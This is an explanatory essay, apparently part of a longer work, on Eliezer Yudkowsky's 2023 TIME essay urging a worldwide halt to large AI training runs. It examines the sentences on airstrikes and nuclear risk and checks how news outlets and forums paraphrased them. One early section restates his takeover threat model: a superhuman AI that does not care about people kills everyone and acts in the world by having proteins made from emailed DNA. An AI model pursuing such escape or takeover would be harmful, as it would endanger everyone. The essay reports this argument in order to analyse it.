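# What Yudkowsky's 2023 Time essay on halting AI training said, and how it was paraphrased

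## What did the essay say, and why was it written?

On 29 March 2023, TIME published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the world's governments to halt the training of large AI models everywhere and indefinitely. Yudkowsky is an American researcher who had by then written about the dangers of AI for two decades. He spends most of the essay arguing that AI smarter than humans will kill everybody if anyone builds it under present conditions. Three paragraphs near the end discuss policy. One sentence in them mentions an airstrike on a data center and another mentions nuclear war, and readers have quarrelled over those two sentences ever since.

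### The author and his institute

TIME's page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2001. It adds that many people regard him as a founder of that field. AGI is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do, and aligning it means getting it to pursue what its makers intend. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

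MIRI began with nearly the opposite purpose. Its chief executive recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into the question, he decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its own staff reported that the technical work did not go well. In December 2020 Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 research push had "largely failed", and in late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone".

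This partly explains why he wrote for a news magazine. MIRI's staff had long thought a treaty against powerful AI would be so hard to get and enforce that they put more hope in a technical fix, though its prospects were poor. By 2023 that hope had shrunk further. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were better than some of the staff had expected, and people outside the field proved willing to listen. The essay seems to have contributed to MIRI's turn to policy as well as reflected it. MIRI's chief executive lists the essay's reception, including a week as TIME's highest-traffic page, among the surprises that pushed the institute toward policy.

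### The pause letter

Someone else's proposal was the immediate reason for the essay, and a few definitions help in reading both. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its output improves. Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images but which also suit this kind of arithmetic. A GPU cluster is a large group of them linked together inside a data center. A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity. The biggest training runs need so much hardware in one place that a government can hope to find and count it, which makes these runs a natural target for restrictions.

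*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked "all AI labs" to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's page is dated 22 March, but Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on it on 29 March, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, gave that day as the date of publication. This is why Yudkowsky could describe the letter as "published today" at the start of his essay. Mathews counted more than 1,200 names on 30 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 by 31 March in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The count stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

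The signers wanted all the key developers to join a pause that outsiders could verify. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the six months, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to be strict enough that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers said they did not want to stop AI development in general, and they closed by looking forward to a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have. They asked for large pools of computing power to be tracked, but did not discuss what should happen if a country refused to take part.

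Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, that he respected the people who had signed, and that the letter was "an improvement on the margin". He agreed with the signers on the direction but thought the problem was larger, and he spends the rest of the essay arguing why.

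### The argument

The letter's signers worried about systems that compete with people at ordinary tasks, while Yudkowsky is concerned with the later point when AI becomes smarter than humans. He writes that nobody can calculate where that point lies and that a lab might pass it without noticing.

The TIME essay's central claim is that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Yudkowsky says he means this as the obvious outcome, not a remote chance. The claim is conditional on current circumstances. He grants that people could, in principle, make something much smarter than themselves and survive. He says this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insight, and probably a different kind of AI from today's, which he describes as "giant inscrutable arrays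 of fractional numbers".

Yudkowsky argues that everyone would die because developers do not know how to make an AI care about people or other sentient life, though he thinks it could in principle be done. An AI without that care could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies. He expects humans to lose to such a capable opponent as completely as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15 (a chess program far stronger than any person), or as the 11th century would lose a war with the 21st. He also argues that such an AI would not stay inside computers. Laboratories already produce proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, which he sees as one way an AI could start building physical things. None of this requires the AI to be conscious, but he says nobody can tell whether these systems are self-aware, and he treats that ignorance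 as a separate reason to stop.

Yudkowsky then says that there is no plan for alignment. He writes that OpenAI openly intended to have some future AI do the alignment work, and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all.

Yudkowsky argues that six months is too short, mainly because of how long the safety work could take. AI research took more than sixty years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023. He writes that making superhuman intelligence safe, only in the sense of not killing everybody, could "very reasonably" take at least half as long. Thirty years is sixty times the length of the pause proposed in the letter. He also thinks AI researchers could not learn from their failures as engineers in other fields do, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

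Yudkowsky writes that many researchers privately expect a catastrophe but keep working because each believes the others would continue anyway. This is a collective action problem, in which people each do what seems sensible individually but together produce a result none of them wants. One lab or country pausing alone does not solve it, so the halt has to be worldwide. He gives the halt no end date because no one can say when the missing science will arrive.

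The essay offers thin proof, as one would expect from a magazine piece. Yudkowsky appeals to "many researchers" without naming any or citing a survey, he dismisses the companies' plans in a few sentences, and his figure of thirty years is a guess. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% might well support a long moratorium on these grounds, but would need much more persuading to accept what Yudkowsky goes on to write about nuclear war, because that part depends mostly on death being nearly certain.

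Yudkowsky's reasons for writing the essay are clearer in the parts that are not argument. He quotes a boast from February by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about making Google "dance" with the new version of the Bing search engine, as a sign of how far the industry was from taking the danger seriously. He also quotes an email his partner sent on 16 March about a child called Nina, who had lost a tooth on the day her mother saw GPT-4's results on standardized tests. When people are grieving in private over whether a daughter will grow up, he writes, the time for "playing political chess about a six-month moratorium" has passed.

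Yudkowsky's most direct explanation for writing the essay was the public's reaction to the risk of extinction from AI. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first hear of this risk, tend to reply "maybe we should not build AGI, then." This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He thought people who react so sanely deserved to hear how bad things were, and that nobody should tell them a six-month pause would fix it.

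### The policy, clause by clause

Yudkowsky writes that "what would actually need to be done" is an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, which must bind governments and militaries too. If the United States goes first, he says, China has to be able to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage. He can imagine one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the level where it starts to talk or plan. He would drop that exception immediately if it complicated matters.

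The paragraph that begins "Shut down all the large GPU clusters" gives a series of commands without saying who should carry them out, though only governments could carry out most of them. The first commands are to close every large cluster and stop every large training run, including those already under way, since the word "new" from the previous paragraph is gone. Next, Yudkowsky calls for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the years. A fixed ceiling would gradually stop restraining anyone, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. He repeats that governments and militaries get no exception. He also calls for "immediate multinational agreements" to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and for the tracking of every GPU sold.

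Yudkowsky mentions force only after all of that, in a single sentence. He writes that if intelligence reports show "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Both instructions describe a readiness to act, and people dispute how far that differs from a call to bomb data centers.

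The trigger is the building of a cluster, which comes well before anyone trains a dangerous model on it. Yudkowsky also writes of the moratorium "being violated" by a country that never joined, although a treaty does not ordinarily bind states outside it. He evidently means the halt to cover every country, whether or not it signed, but he does not defend that in these paragraphs.

He also gives no figure for how big a "large" cluster is. He does not name a body that would judge the intelligence, describe any warning or ultimatum before a strike, or mention the people who might be in the building. The sentence about the airstrike does not address a country that joins the agreement and then cheats. Critics may fairly object to these omissions, but summaries of the essay should not fill them in.

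The paragraph after the airstrike passage begins "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests". Yudkowsky argues that a superhuman AI would kill the people of the country that built it along with everyone else, so no country can win a race to build one, and anyone who talks of arms races "is a fool". He calls it "not a policy but a fact of nature" that "we all live or die as one". If he is right, a strike on a forbidden cluster would protect even the country whose cluster it destroys, though he does not say this and that country might not agree.

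The essay's next sentence calls on governments to state openly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", meaning a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons. This ranking makes sense given Yudkowsky's premises, since a nuclear war might leave survivors and he expects superhuman AI to leave none. The same sentence calls on "allied nuclear countries" to make it explicit that they are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to make large training runs less likely. He does not write who would fire first, and readers have interpreted the sentence in incompatible ways.

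By accepting that risk, the allies would lower the chance of large training runs. Yudkowsky's scheme treats any large run outside the agreement as dangerous, without requiring evidence that the particular run would have ended the world. The sentence therefore depends heavily on the argument before it. Accepting the risk looks mad if a typical large run is fairly safe, but refusing it looks mad if such a run is likely to kill eight billion people.

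He presents all this as necessary for survival, but gives little sign that he expected it to happen. He writes that if governments adopted such a policy, he and his partner would hold each other and say "that a miracle happened".

### Six elements for checking a summary

A short summary has to leave out most of the above, but omitting or altering any of six elements would change the essay's proposal to use force.

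| Element | In the essay | A change that alters the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | States that have joined an agreement, some of them nuclear-armed | Private persons act, or one state on its own |
| Against what | A GPU cluster in a data center | The target becomes researchers, companies or a whole country |
| Where | In a country outside the agreement | Anywhere, including the allies' own territory |
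| On what condition | An agreement exists, and intelligence shows that the country is building a cluster | The strike should happen now, or whatever the country does |
| By what means | An airstrike, if it comes to that | Nuclear weapons, or sabotage by individuals |
| Attitude to nuclear risk | Accept "some risk" of a nuclear exchange, and rank extinction by AI as worse | Nuclear war becomes a goal, or the risk disappears |

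The airstrike sentence explicitly gives the target, the place and the means. Who acts has to be inferred, because the imperatives have no subject, but the context strongly suggests states. The same paragraph calls for multinational agreements, the next one mentions allied countries, and hardly anyone except a state has both an intelligence service and an air force. Half of the condition is also implicit, since a country can be "outside the agreement" only if an agreement exists, and in March 2023 there was none.

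The word order of the airstrike sentence also matters, because the place and condition come first and the airstrike comes last. A quotation that starts at "be willing" is accurate word for word, but it keeps only the target and the means. Someone who sees nothing else may gather something from the word "rogue", but can't tell that the data center is in a country that has stayed out of a treaty, or even that there is a treaty.

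The attitude to nuclear risk combines the claim that extinction is worse than nuclear war with the claim that some added risk of nuclear war is acceptable to stop a training run. Someone can accept the first claim, as most people presumably do, and still reject the second, for instance because they doubt that the run would cause extinction.

### The magazine's headlines and picture

The essay has had more than one headline. Most people now use the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*, which was already the wording of an item on the technology news site Slashdot on the day of publication. TIME's author page lists the essay as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", above a line in which Yudkowsky "warns that we've entered a bleak scenario". The web address has a shorter version of that second headline.

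Neither headline contains any of the six elements. A reader could guess at the halt from "Shut It All Down", but not that it would be worldwide or that anyone might enforce it. The other headline tells a reader only that Yudkowsky wanted more than the letter's signers did. The article was also behind a paywall in some countries, so readers there without a subscription may have been able to read little beyond the headline.

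The author page shows the milder headline next to an image with the file name "AI-mushroom-cloud". The image is undated, so it may not be the one that readers saw in March 2023, and the page doesn't indicate who chose it. The essay mentions nuclear war in one sentence, and neither headline mentions it.

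## Did it call for bombing data centers?

Other outlets did put the use of force in their headlines. Futurism, a technology news site, covered the essay under "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI". Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, includes that wording and the line below it, "Won't that just make enemies of AI?" The headline is about half right. The essay does propose an airstrike on a data center, but it asks governments to be willing to carry one out in a particular case, a condition the headline omits.

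### The headline and the article under it

Futurism's headline roughly keeps two of the six elements in the essay's proposal to use force, the target and the means. "Bombing" is a fair word for an airstrike, and GPU clusters are housed in data centers, though so are many machines that store email or run online shops. The headline omits who would act, where, on what condition, and any mention of nuclear risk. Without those details, many readers in March 2023 probably thought of the data centers that American companies were already running. Under the essay's plan, the US government would close those without bombing them.

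The words "to Stop Rise of AI" also misrepresent the plan by presenting bombing as the way to stop AI. Yudkowsky proposes closing the clusters, capping computing power, tracking GPUs and getting states to agree. He reserves airstrikes for a cluster built by a country outside that agreement.

Futurism's article is more accurate than its headline. It quotes most of the shutdown commands and the whole airstrike sentence, but it splits that sentence at the semicolon, inserting "he advised" and capitalizing "Be willing", so the last part looks like a separate instruction. It also stops quoting the commands just before the one about multinational agreements, so readers reach "a country outside the agreement" without having been told of any agreement. In its own words, it says Yudkowsky wants AI shut down "by any means necessary", with "hell to pay" if "anyone" violates the "future anti-AI sanctions".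 The essay names only one military means, an airstrike, and refers to a country rather than to "anyone".

A short headline can keep part of the condition. In the trade press, Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* quotes the end of Yudkowsky's sentence and uses "calling for" only for a ban on large GPU clusters, which he did call for outright. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* omits the treaty, but "may" at least implies that something else has to happen first.

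Others went further than Futurism. Gianluca Riccio, on the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, wrote that an expert considered bombing data centers the only way to stop AI. He named the same three signers of the pause letter as Futurism (Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Andrew Yang), so he may have worked from its article. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* mockingly turned the proposal into a plain order.

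### Calling for an act and asking for readiness

Suppose a town council passes a law that lets the police break down a door when someone refuses to leave a condemned building. A councillor who votes for it accepts that the police may break down some doors. But a newspaper that reported "Councillor calls for police to break down doors" would mislead its readers, because she would prefer that the law persuade everyone to leave without the police breaking down any doors.

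The airstrike sentence has the same form. In it, Yudkowsky asks for a conditional commitment, a declared willingness to act if a stated thing happens. Unlike a call for bombing, this request may get him what he wants without any bombs, if the threat persuades other countries not to build the cluster.

Yudkowsky made a similar comparison himself in the first of two clarifications he posted on Twitter, on 30 and 31 March 2023. A copy of the TIME essay on the Effective Altruism Forum includes both at the end. In the first, he writes that passing a law means jailing people who defy it and shooting them if they try to escape, and that a treaty that works may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. In the second, he adds that governments should say in advance what would make them use force, and he blames both world wars on a lack of clarity about this.

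The main limit of the comparison with a law is that a town's law covers everyone in the town, but a treaty usually covers only the countries that signed it. Yudkowsky concedes this in his March 31 note, where he calls it "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it will strike a country outside it. Some of his defenders concede less. After an attack on the property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Shapira debated the airstrike sentence in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* with John Alioto, an AI engineer who considered it violent rhetoric. Shapira argued that Yudkowsky had only been clarifying how "any strictly-enforced global treaty has to work". Whether state force counts as violence is a separate question, but Shapira's description is too mild, because most treaties are not enforced by bombing countries that never joined them.

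The condition also softens the proposal less if it is likely to be met. If every country that could afford a large cluster joined the agreement, the threat might never be carried out. If a great power stayed out, the allies could have to decide within months whether to strike. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* considers the second case. It names the United States and China as the countries most likely to strike each other's data centers, and concludes that a strike by either would start a war.

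In his March 30 note, Yudkowsky writes that threatening actions like the strike and never having to take them is "not very morally distinct" from taking them. So on his own view, the condition leaves him about as answerable for the strike as if he had called for it directly. The condition still matters for accuracy because it determines what he asked governments to do in March 2023, which did not include bombing anything.

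### What the headline gets right

Some people who object to Futurism's headline overstate their case. Yudkowsky's essay does mention an airstrike, in a list he introduces as "what would actually need to be done". He raised the idea himself, and he stood by it in the March 31 note.

Yudkowsky also means the threat seriously. A bluff would not deter a country that saw through it, so a government that adopted his policy would have to be ready to carry out the airstrike. In the same sentence, he tells governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. It is accurate to write that Yudkowsky called for bombing a data center *if* a country outside a global agreement builds one. Supporters who say he never proposed bombing anything describe the essay less accurately than Futurism did.

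### A correction on the forum

An exchange in the Effective Altruism Forum's first discussion of the essay shows how hard the sentence is to summarize well, even for people who are trying. One commenter, alarmed by the proposal, described it as a call for military strikes. Another replied, for people who had not read the essay, that Yudkowsky was asking governments to adopt clear policies on potential strikes "in certain circumstances" and was not calling for any specific strike "right now". The first commenter edited the summary, and the second thought the new version was better.

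Only the edited version survives. In it, Yudkowsky wants governments to "pre-commit to pre-emptive military strikes" on any country that lets someone build powerful AI, including nuclear powers. A footnote marks the part about nuclear powers as the commenter's own assumption. This is a big improvement on "calls for bombing data centers" because it specifies who would act, and "pre-commit" makes clear that the strike would come later, if at all. But it makes the country the target, whereas the essay's target is a building, and it omits the agreement, even though two careful people had just worked on the wording and were both content with it.

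"Pre-emptive" is also slightly inaccurate, although Yudkowsky uses it himself in the March 31 note. Strictly, a pre-emptive strike answers an attack that is about to happen, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later. An airstrike on a half-built cluster is preventive, since nobody has yet trained anything on it. Governments find preventive strikes much harder to justify than pre-emptive ones.

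A supporter of the policy in the thread then erred the other way, describing it as "international treaties with teeth". Someone replied that the essay goes "considerably beyond" this, because it would have the allies attack countries "whether or not they sign up", and that the abstract phrase "with teeth" hides a war. A defender cited the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. If a country refused to join it and then openly flouted it, he asked, wouldn't that country expect retaliation, possibly military?

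That is a reasonable question, and it makes the proposal look less strange. The same defender also said that the allies would try diplomacy first, then economic sanctions, and only then force. A sensible government probably would, but the essay doesn't describe these steps. The March 30 note does mention sanctions, but as one of the drawbacks of treaties in general, not as a step before the airstrike. This defense therefore misstates the essay too, as Futurism's headline did by leaving out the condition.

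### What would set off the strike

The two forum commenters might have had an easier time if Yudkowsky had always described the trigger in the same way, but he has used at least three descriptions. One is in the essay. The March 31 note gives a narrower one near its start and returns to a broad one near its end. In his TED talk, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he spoke of risking a shooting conflict to destroy "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country", meaning a country that has not joined the agreement. The differences are easiest to see if such a country builds a large cluster to forecast the weather.

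| Where | What sets off the strike | Does the weather cluster count? |
|---|---|---|
| The essay | A country outside the agreement "is building a GPU cluster" | Yes |
| March 31 note, near the start | A non-signatory is building a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth" | Only if someone decides that it could be used to train dangerous AI |
| March 31 note, near the end | "a GPU farm built by a non-signatory country" | Yes |
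| TED talk | An "unmonitored" data center in a non-signatory country | Not if the country lets outsiders monitor it |

The second row may mean the same as the first to Yudkowsky. He thinks any large cluster could produce the AI that kills everyone, so "might kill everyone on Earth" may just be his way of describing one. For anyone less sure of that, the phrase is a real restriction, and intelligence services would need to learn much more to apply it. Satellites can show that a large data center is being built, but they can hardly show what programs its owners will run there in two years. The essay's trigger is therefore easier to check but harder to defend, because under it the allies would bomb a country over a building that might have been harmless.

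Yudkowsky presents the March 31 note as what he meant all along, but it partly revises the condition for a strike, since the essay doesn't limit strikes to clusters that might kill everyone. Critics who use the broad version have read the essay correctly, and a summary of what he published on March 29 should use it too. The word "unmonitored" in the talk is a bigger change than it looks, because it suggests that a country could stay out of the agreement, build its data center and still avoid an attack by letting inspectors in. Neither the essay nor the note offers that option.

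The precedent Yudkowsky cites in the March 31 note, Israel's 1981 bombing of the unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor Osirak, fits the broad trigger. He argues that without the raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait. A forum commenter offered the same example, along with Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and noted that neither raid led to a war, though historians still argue about the effects of the first. Another commenter pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Israel also acted more or less alone. The raids show that a state can bomb an unfinished facility over what it might later produce and avoid a war, but they are weaker evidence on whether an alliance may impose its treaty on a country that refused to sign.

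### The word "rogue"

Futurism's headline also leaves out the word "rogue". Yudkowsky used that word to limit the airstrikes to particular data centers and exclude ordinary ones.

The word "rogue" also makes the target sound guiltier than the rest of the sentence does. People usually call something rogue when it has escaped control or broken the rules, like a trader who ignores his bank's limits. But a data center in a country outside the agreement may break no rule that the country ever accepted, and its government may even have paid for it. The word makes the strike sound like law enforcement, when it could be an attack on a state project on that state's own soil.

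At least one sympathetic forum commenter read it the first way, taking a "rogue data centre" to be one run by a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Someone replied that, unless the group worked from a ship in international waters, its data centre would be in some country, and bombing it would seriously violate that country's territory. Yudkowsky's own sentence, in which a country is building the cluster, supports the reply.

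A profile of Yudkowsky in the Indian newspaper DT Next applies the word "rogue" to nations, where the essay applies it to a data center. Its writer disagrees with him about bombing data centers "if rogue nations threaten to develop superhuman AI in violation of international agreements". This is a much better summary than Futurism's headline because it mentions states and includes a condition. But the country in the essay violates no agreement of its own, and it only has to build a cluster, not threaten to develop superhuman AI. Both differences make the strike easier to justify, though the writer rejects the policy and had no obvious reason to soften it.

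## Did it call for nuclear war?

Yudkowsky mentions nuclear weapons in one sentence of the TIME essay, just after the passage on the airstrike. People have read at least four claims into that sentence.

| Claim | Is it in the essay? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war would be less bad than extinction by AI | Yes, as a ranking of what governments should prevent |
| States should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange in order to stop large training runs | Yes, outright |
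| States should threaten nuclear strikes on countries that build AI | No |
| States should launch such strikes | No |

Yudkowsky ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing "a full nuclear exchange". Strictly, this only ranks two things to prevent, but on his premises he would evidently choose nuclear war over extinction if those were the only options. He accepts a risk of nuclear war when he asks "allied nuclear countries" to declare themselves willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange". He writes nothing about threatening anyone with a nuclear weapon or firing one.

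Governments often accept a risk of nuclear war without threatening to start one. The countries that sent weapons to Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion accepted some risk that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone would call those shipments a threat to launch a nuclear attack on Russia.

Still, the sentence is loosely written for something so important. Yudkowsky identifies the allies as nuclear powers but doesn't explain what role their weapons play. He also doesn't say which side would fire first in an "exchange." If the target country fired first and the allies fired back, the allies would be using nuclear weapons while carrying out his plan, though only in retaliation. Even if nobody fired, the allies' arsenals would probably make the target country more hesitant to retaliate against an attack, because the allies could destroy it. So a government that received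 this declaration from several nuclear powers might well feel threatened with nuclear weapons, although the declaration contains no such threat.

### Vice's article, line by line

Vice ran its article on the essay under a picture of the first nuclear test, and TIME's author page pairs the essay with a mushroom cloud. The Vice article is useful for checking the four claims against the essay because its writer makes several of them and also quotes the essay's sentences.

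| Vice's wording | Comparison with the essay |
|---|---|
| "Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI" (headline) | Close to Yudkowsky's ranking, provided that advanced AI means extinction |
| Countries should "use the threat of nuclear war" | Not in the essay, where the allies go ahead despite a risk of nuclear war |
| The world must "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology" | Not in the essay, where the only strike is an airstrike on a data center |
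| His measures "would inevitably cause a wider war" | The writer's forecast, placed in a sentence about what Yudkowsky believes; he writes of "some risk" |
| Great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange" | Not in the essay, which ranks such an exchange as the lesser disaster and doesn't recommend one |

The headline is the most accurate of these lines, because Yudkowsky does prefer nuclear war to the extinction he expects from advanced AI. But it omits his reason, so a reader who pictures advanced AI as just a better chatbot will think he is deranged.

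"Threaten to nuke countries" is wrong. It replaces the airstrike with a nuclear weapon, the data center with a country, and the building of a cluster with research. The article quotes the airstrike and nuclear sentences in full further down, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. Two smaller errors suggest that the writer worked fast. The writer changes the ceiling on computing power to a ceiling on "power draw", which is electricity, and puts quotation marks around "anything but a conflict of national interests", a phrase that Yudkowsky didn't write.

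None of these errors undermines the writer's stronger objection, that an airstrike on the United States or China would start a war whatever Yudkowsky intended. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over the United States, and the writer could not imagine it answering the bombing of a data center in San Antonio with anything less than full military force. The writer thought China would be no more patient. A full nuclear exchange between them would kill billions of people, and the damage to the climate would starve billions more.

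Yudkowsky wants both countries inside the agreement, and in his March 31 note he imagines them as allies, which partly answers the writer. But he exempts neither country if it stays out, so the writer can fairly ask what would happen then. The writer is also probably right that a war would follow. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he tells governments to fear a "shooting conflict" less than a breach of the moratorium.

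The argument is weakest where the writer goes from a war to a full nuclear exchange without justifying that step. Two nuclear powers can fight without using their nuclear weapons, though nobody would want to rely on that.

The writer also doubts that one nuclear power could talk another out of working on AI in the political climate of 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was "effectively dead", the Pentagon was modernizing its weapons, and China was building more. The writer argues, too, that nuclear weapons already exist, while the AI that Yudkowsky fears might never be built. This last point is a disagreement about how likely extinction is, which explains much of the quarrel over the nuclear sentence.

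### What Yudkowsky said he meant

In his March 31 note, Yudkowsky replies that the TIME piece "did not suggest nuclear strikes" on countries that refuse to sign. He says the allies should be willing to destroy the data center even if the country building it has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in response. When he quotes his own phrase about running a risk of nuclear exchange, he adds in brackets that the other country would initiate it. He also rules out using nuclear weapons first: "The taboo against first use of nuclear weapons continues to make sense to me."

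Those five bracketed words would have prevented much of the trouble had the essay included them. They fit the original sentence well, and the preceding passage on airstrikes supports them, since an airstrike on a nuclear power is an obvious way to risk a nuclear exchange without wanting one.

Yudkowsky then explains why governments should announce all this beforehand. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China believe a large training run could wipe out humanity, and that Russia starts building a large cluster. Russia threatens to answer any attack on it with nuclear weapons. The greatest danger is that Russia expects this threat to make the allies back down when they have already decided to strike. Russia would then finish the cluster, the allies would bomb it, and both sides would be in a nuclear war that Russia could have avoided if it had known what the allies would do. Yudkowsky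 adds that the allies should be explicit even if they are mistaken about AI, because Russia needs to know how they will act.

This is sound but incomplete. Clarity prevents the war only if Russia would rather give up the cluster than fight once it believes the allies. If Russia thinks giving in once will invite further demands, both sides may understand each other perfectly and still go to war.

The example also goes further than the essay, in which the allies accept "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. In the note, they would stop Russia even if nuclear retaliation were completely certain. So Yudkowsky rejects a misreading but retracts nothing from the essay, and he makes the risk he is willing to accept look larger.

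Yudkowsky also argues that if he had meant nuclear first use, he would have said so "very clearly", because nobody should be vague about it. This is good evidence about his intentions, given how bluntly he writes about the airstrike. But the argument is awkward for him, since he had been vague on the subject two days earlier.

### Did someone have to mislead the readers?

Yudkowsky blames other people for the misreading that his essay called for nuclear war. He hopes his meaning is clear on a plain reading to anyone who hasn't "previously been lied-to" about the essay. He advises anyone who heard otherwise to put less trust in the person who told them.

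A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, copied the note into a discussion there and disagreed with this part. The commenter thought some LessWrong users had probably read the essay quickly and arrived at the nuclear reading on their own. This was a guess, but the commenter was friendly to Yudkowsky, and the users mostly knew his work and had little reason to distort it.

Other evidence also suggests that people could misread the essay without having been lied to about it. One LessWrong user referred to Yudkowsky's "calls for nuclear strikes on AI centers", but withdrew the claim after going back to the essay and finding airstrikes and acts of war but nothing about nuking other countries. He said he had misremembered. The person who corrected him was angry, but still called it "an understandable thing to misread him on initially". Vice's writer had the essay and quoted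 the sentence at length, so that mistake can also be explained without a lie by someone else.

Some readers, however, worked out the intended meaning without help. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted both policy paragraphs, found the nuclear part "somewhat vaguer" than the rest, and decided it only made sense as a threat to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries. That is essentially what Yudkowsky says he meant. The critic thought it was a terrible idea, but offered to edit the post if Yudkowsky had meant something else.

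Yudkowsky is right about what the text says but too confident about how people read it. His intended meaning is the best reading, but readers have to connect the nuclear sentence to the airstrike in the previous paragraph to see it. Someone who reads quickly, or sees the nuclear sentence quoted alone, can miss it in good faith.

### When would a strike save lives?

Even someone who understands the sentence perfectly may think the policy monstrous, and simple arithmetic shows why honest people end up so far apart. The calculation below is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let

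- *r* be the amount by which a strike lowers the chance of human extinction,
- *q* be the chance that the strike leads to a nuclear exchange,
- *s* be the share of the world's people whom that exchange would kill.

If *p* is the chance of extinction without a strike, the expected share of people who die is *p*. With a strike it is about (*p* − *r*) from AI plus *q* × *s* from the war. The strike therefore lowers expected deaths only if

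*r* > *q* × *s*.

(This ignores the people in the building, and it slightly overcounts, because nobody can die twice.)

Suppose the chance of a nuclear exchange is 20% and it would kill 60% of humanity. The expected death toll is then 12% of everyone alive, or 960 million out of 8 billion people. Suppose also that the strike halves the risk of extinction, because the country might rebuild the cluster elsewhere.

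| Chance of extinction without a strike | Drop in that chance | Expected share killed by nuclear war | Effect on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5 points | 12 points | 3 billion fewer |
| 10% | 5 points | 12 points | 560 million more |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 12 points | 920 million more |

The top row is roughly Yudkowsky's position. Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of his harshest critics, puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of annihilation "at above 95%". The middle row is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which Torres also cites, of about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. Someone who accepts the bottom row's estimate would have to reject the strike, even if it removed all risk of extinction, unless the chance of a nuclear exchange was below about one in sixty.

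People in all three rows can accept the essay's ranking of the two disasters, since they differ only about the odds.

The calculation also poses a problem for Yudkowsky's supporters. In his Russian example retaliation is certain, so *q* is 100%. If the retaliation grew into a war that killed 60% of humanity, a strike that halved a 99% risk would no longer be worth it, since 49.5 is less than 60. The strike would have to remove about three-fifths of the risk. A limited nuclear reply might kill far fewer people, in which case the strike would be worth it again.

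The case for a strike also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which may be only a little even when the risk is huge. If a dozen other countries were about to build the same AI, bombing one cluster would hardly help. The strike makes sense on Yudkowsky's premises only if the moratorium is holding nearly everywhere else.

Finally, the sum counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and someone who gives them a lot of weight will accept a much higher risk of nuclear war. If extinction counted as a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, the strike would be the better choice even in the 1% row. Yudkowsky doesn't make this argument in the essay's policy paragraphs, but a tweet he wrote three days later led critics to suspect that he was relying on it.

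### The case that ultimatums fail

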